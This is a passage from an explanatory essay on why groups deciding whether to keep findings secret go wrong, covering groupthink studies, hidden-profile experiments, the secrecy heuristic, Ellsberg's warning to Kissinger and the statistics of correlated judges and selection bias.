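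Directive leaders had the most consistent effect. Their groups generally mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer solutions. Aldag and Fuller thought this was true almost by definition, because a leader who presses one answer is already limiting discussion of others.

Isolation from outsiders matters most for secrecy, but only one of the 11 studies tested it. In that study, business students in isolated teams considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, as Janis predicted. Contrary to his theory, they felt more vulnerable than other teams and consulted experts more often. The students were free to look for experts, but a group with a secret may be forbidden to consult them even if it knows whom to ask.

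Groupthink experiments continued to give mixed results. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues found that cohesive groups made poor decisions when their members' self-esteem was threatened, although Esser notes that groups with neither cohesion nor threat also did badly. The most ambitious experiment, published by Park in 2000, used 64 teams of four students and confirmed only two of 23 predictions, according to Rose (2011) in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) drew lessons from the theory's history about how to evaluate theories.

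These experiments can't settle the matter, because most gave students less than an hour to solve an imaginary problem with nothing at stake. Officials who have worked together for years and fear that a mistake could start an epidemic may behave differently, but that possibility isn't evidence for the theory. After the Covid pandemic began, Aldag compared groupthink to the chupacabra, a legendary beast that people blame for dead livestock.

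Janis himself wrote in 1989 that an investigator should diagnose groupthink only after finding nearly all of its symptoms, not just a few, along with the conditions that lead to it and the faults it is predicted to cause. That requires a detailed record of who said what, which outsiders don't have for the 1974 talks between IBM and the NSA or the 2026 decisions about encryption.

### What only one member knows

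Groups can also go wrong without any pressure to conform, because their members fail to combine what they know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" problems, in which each member's facts point to the wrong answer and only the combined facts point to the right one. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges comparing two candidates, and the same numbers can be applied to a decision about secrecy.

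Suppose three officials must decide whether to publish a finding. They all know the same three reasons against publication, and each knows two reasons in favour that the others don't. Each therefore counts three reasons against and two in favour, and votes to withhold the finding. But together they know six reasons in favour and only three against, so if the reasons are equally strong, they should have published.

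*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the original experiment, run at Miami University in Ohio. Students in groups of four chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four good and four bad. The rest of the information was neutral. When every member read all of it, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

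In another 38 groups, the experimenters gave each member only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, and divided up some of the rivals' bad points. Each group's members still had all the information between them, and the experimenters had warned them that their colleagues might know different things. Only seven of these groups (18%) chose A, and all seven included at least two members who had favoured A before the discussion.

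Discussion even made the mistake more common. In the groups that the experimenters had steered towards one rival, support for that rival rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% afterwards. In what they later wrote down from memory, members of the misled groups included more of the winner's good points than before, but not significantly more of its bad ones.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in a 2012 meta-analysis, whose main results Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (2021). The quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with the amount of unique information its members pooled, and at 0.25 with how much they focused their discussion on such information. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures statistically account for about 31% and 6% of the variation in decision quality. It therefore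 seems to matter more that members mention the crucial facts at all than that they discuss them at length. A correlation can't prove this, because abler groups may both share more and decide better.

Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, cite the same meta-analysis as finding that groups are eight times less likely to reach the best decision when they face a hidden profile. In their own experiment, 23 of the 44 groups still chose correctly.

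Members make the problem worse by announcing their opinions early. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups solved a hidden profile when they exchanged facts before opinions, but only 7% did when they started with opinions. People also judge a fact more favourably when it fits the view they already hold. One team calculated that almost half of groups would fail for this reason even if their members shared every fact.

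Disagreement can help groups make better decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, studied 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved the problem. Groups that began divided did significantly better, even when no member started with the right answer, mainly because they discussed the choice more intensively. Stasser and Titus looked for a similar benefit in 1985 and did not find it. Assigning people to argue for particular options seems less useful than real disagreement. In a study that Nicholson and colleagues cite, assigning positions brought out more unique information but did not improve the decisions.

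*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) tested whether a language model could help people with this kind of task by leading the discussion. According to *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), the model got members to share more information but did not improve their final decisions.

Among the secrecy cases, the bird flu board's first advice comes closest to a hidden profile. Fouchier and Kawaoka knew that their viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets, but some of the people judging the papers had not understood this. The board was unanimous at first and then divided after the misunderstanding was corrected. The match is imperfect because the two virologists were not on the board.

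In the experiments, somebody in the group always has the missing fact, but in a closed group nobody may have it. The Californian team could not have learned through better discussion that an antitoxin in the national stockpile would neutralize their toxin, because none of them knew it. The scientists who could find out did not have the strain.

### How secrecy changes the way people listen

People seem to trust information more when they think it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2013) tested this in *The Secrecy Heuristic* with three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, participants gave more weight to secret information than to public information when recommending what to do about foreign political candidates. In the second, participants judged the information in State Department and National Security Council documents to be of higher quality when they believed the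 documents were secret.

In the third experiment, which also used a National Security Council document, participants rated the document more highly when the experimenters presented it as secret. They also thought better of other people's decisions when those were based on secret information. In *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, published in The New York Times, the researchers described one of their tests, which used two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. Both papers had long been public, so the participants were responding to the secrecy label.

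The participants in the experiments gave papers extra credit just for being labelled secret. Trusting a secret paper more is sometimes reasonable, since a government may have taken more care over it or used better sources. But a group that gives credit for the label alone will overrate a classified warning that a finding is dangerous and underrate a published argument that it is not. The experiments don't show how large this effect is among officials, who read secret documents every day and may have learned to doubt them.

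Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, thought that officials do learn this, but slowly. He had worked for the Pentagon and RAND and had held many special clearances. In late 1968 Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter the government, asked him for advice on Vietnam. Ellsberg warned Kissinger what such clearances would do to him, according to a passage from Ellsberg's memoir in Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010).

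Ellsberg said Kissinger would first feel excited, and then foolish for having written about these subjects without knowing the secrets. After about two weeks he would start to think that everyone without the secrets was a fool. He would need another two or three years to discover that secret information is often wrong and leaves out a great deal.

In the meantime he would find it hard to learn from people without the clearances. Whenever they gave him advice, he would ask himself, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" In Ellsberg's experience, officials find this question so tiring that they give up and stop listening. They also have to lie about what they know, so they come to treat outsiders as people to manipulate.

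This is Ellsberg's own account of a private conversation, in a book published more than 30 years later. The Nation's *Who Will Tell the People?*, a largely admiring review, says his understanding of his relations with others is "at least open to question". But Ellsberg said he had seen the effect in himself, his superiors and his colleagues. The experiments support his claim that people overvalue secrets, though they did not test whether people with clearances stop listening.

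Insiders are sometimes right to discount outsiders' criticism. Critics of DES suspected that the patterns in its tables were a trap door, but IBM's designers knew they were a defence. However, someone who has correctly dismissed several such critics may also dismiss one like Eric Johnson, who found the weak points in the evidence about the new botulinum toxin without seeing its sequence.

### Nine judges or one

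An organization might hope to correct individual mistakes by adding more people to the group. Suppose nine judges vote on whether to publish, each has a 70% chance of being right, and they err independently. The majority is right if at least five of them are. Writing C(9, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of nine, the chance of this is the sum, for *k* from 5 to 9, of

C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9 − *k*),

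which comes to about 90%. If the nine always make the same mistakes, however, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and eight of the judges add nothing.

Most real groups lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose all nine judges rely on one briefing, which is sound 80% of the time. Each judge has an 80% chance of being right if the briefing is sound and a 30% chance if it is misleading, so each is still right 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). A majority of the nine is right about 98% of the time when the briefing is sound, but only about 10% of the time when it is misleading. Overall, the majority is right about 80% of the time.

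Even a hundred judges would do no better with that briefing, because adding judges only makes the majority more likely to follow it. Adding one person who can check the briefing against another source may improve the decision more than adding dozens who can't.

Security clearance can lead people to make the same errors, because those cleared for the same secret read the same documents, hear the same experts, and can't easily check what they learn with someone who knows the subject from elsewhere. The wrong explanation of the Castle Bravo explosion may have lasted so long partly because readers of the secret records could mistake each repetition for confirmation.

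People who work for the same employer may also judge a finding in similar ways, even if they never discuss it, because they share training, professional habits and an interest in the organization's reputation. If publishing would hurt the company, it would hurt all of them. An outsider has biases too, but they are more likely to be different ones.

Early agreement then makes it harder for a group to notice a shared mistake. Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues, in *Biased information search in group decision making*, found that the more members of a group favoured the same option before the discussion, the more strongly the group preferred information supporting it. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* identifies hidden profiles as a case where it is wrong to treat members' judgements as independent.

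People with clearance can still disagree. The members of the bird flu board all heard the same classified briefing and then split 12 to 6, perhaps because they came from different professions.

### Which explanation fits which case

The split vote is hard to reconcile with groupthink. Members voiced their doubts, and Michael Osterholm put his in writing. The board also held a second meeting after its first decision and got advice from outside experts, both remedies that Janis recommended. Members complained about the choice of experts and the loss of managed access. The agency's control over the speakers and the options explains these complaints better than a desire for harmony does.

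Groupthink also explains little about overclassification. An official who marks an email Secret usually does so alone. Fear of being blamed for a disclosure is enough to produce needless secrecy, even among people who think for themselves.

People at the NSA disagreed about the flaw behind EternalBlue, but the discussion included no one from the hospitals and companies that would suffer if the tool leaked. Anthropic's writers knew about the caveat missing from the public version of the August report, since they had put it in the private one.

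Some of Janis's narrower claims hold up better than his theory as a whole. There is reasonable evidence that directive leaders and poor procedures restrict discussion. Isolation from outsiders is also a plausible danger, though researchers have rarely tested it. A company could therefore improve its decisions by asking reviewers to write down the facts and their own views before they hear the chief executive's, whether or not groupthink exists as Janis described it.

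The explanations also differ in whether they predict too much secrecy or too little. Groupthink can lead to either error, depending on what the leader wants, and so can hidden profiles, depending on which facts everyone in the group knows. Lopsided blame and an exaggerated respect for secret warnings push officials towards withholding. Researchers who want credit for a discovery and journals that want an important paper have incentives to favour release. The French physicists who published in 1939 had a financial incentive to do so, and were not a closed group suppressing dissent.

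Making a group answer to outsiders changes how its members behave, but the evidence on whether it improves their decisions is mixed. In one experiment that Esser reviews, groups that had to account for their decisions found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly, and made better, less risky decisions. A second experiment found similar changes in behaviour only in groups of men. In a hidden-profile study that Nicholson and colleagues cite, accountability to an outside audience improved neither the exchange of information nor the decision.

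These results are compatible, because accountability gives members a reason to be careful but doesn't give them information they lack. Accountability may also increase secrecy, because outsiders notice a harmful release more easily than a needless secret. An outside reviewer can counter this by checking for both kinds of error, but only with access to the finding.

### The secrets missing from the record

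All these explanations rest on secrets that became public, which are not a fair sample. If a group withholds a dangerous method and nobody ever rediscovers it, the group has succeeded and historians have nothing to study. A group that withholds a cure by mistake may leave just as little evidence. The record therefore lacks both the best and the worst decisions to withhold, and nobody knows how many there are of each.

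The effect can be very large. Suppose 10 of 100 secrets are mistakes. If 60% of the mistakes become public, perhaps through leaks, but only 10% of the sound decisions do, the public learns of six mistakes and nine sound decisions. Now suppose 80 of the 100 are mistakes. If only 10% of the mistakes become public, while officials proudly reveal 60% of the sound decisions, the public learns of eight mistakes and twelve sound decisions. In both cases, 40% of the known secrets are mistakes, although the true rate is 10% in the first and 80% in the second.

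Aldag and Fuller made a related criticism of Janis. They argued that most support for groupthink came from studies of disasters, which could not show what causes disasters because successful groups might have behaved in the same way. Isolation and strong leadership may be just as common among groups that kept a secret wisely. Janis also examined two successes, but that is too few to show how often such groups do well.

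Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a decision. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn a group has failed infer that its discussions were poor. The same bias can affect anyone who studies the NSA's handling of EternalBlue after WannaCry, or who reads the atmospheric ignition report knowing that no ignition occurred.

Herek, Janis and Huth partly avoided the problem by comparing outcomes across 19 international crises. They scored separately how well American leaders had made their decisions and how things turned out. Esser reports that decisions with more procedural faults tended to have worse results. This supports the last step in Janis's theory, that poor procedure leads to poor outcomes, but not his account of why the procedure was poor. The problem remains in part because the historians who had described those decisions knew how each crisis ended.

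The appeals panel and the 2006 audit of records withdrawn from the National Archives are less affected by this selection, because reviewers examined documents that had caused no scandal. But requesters choose which documents to appeal, and agencies had chosen which records to withdraw. Reviewers could estimate the error rate more reliably by drawing secrets at random and judging each on its contents, but agencies would first need to know how many secrets they have.
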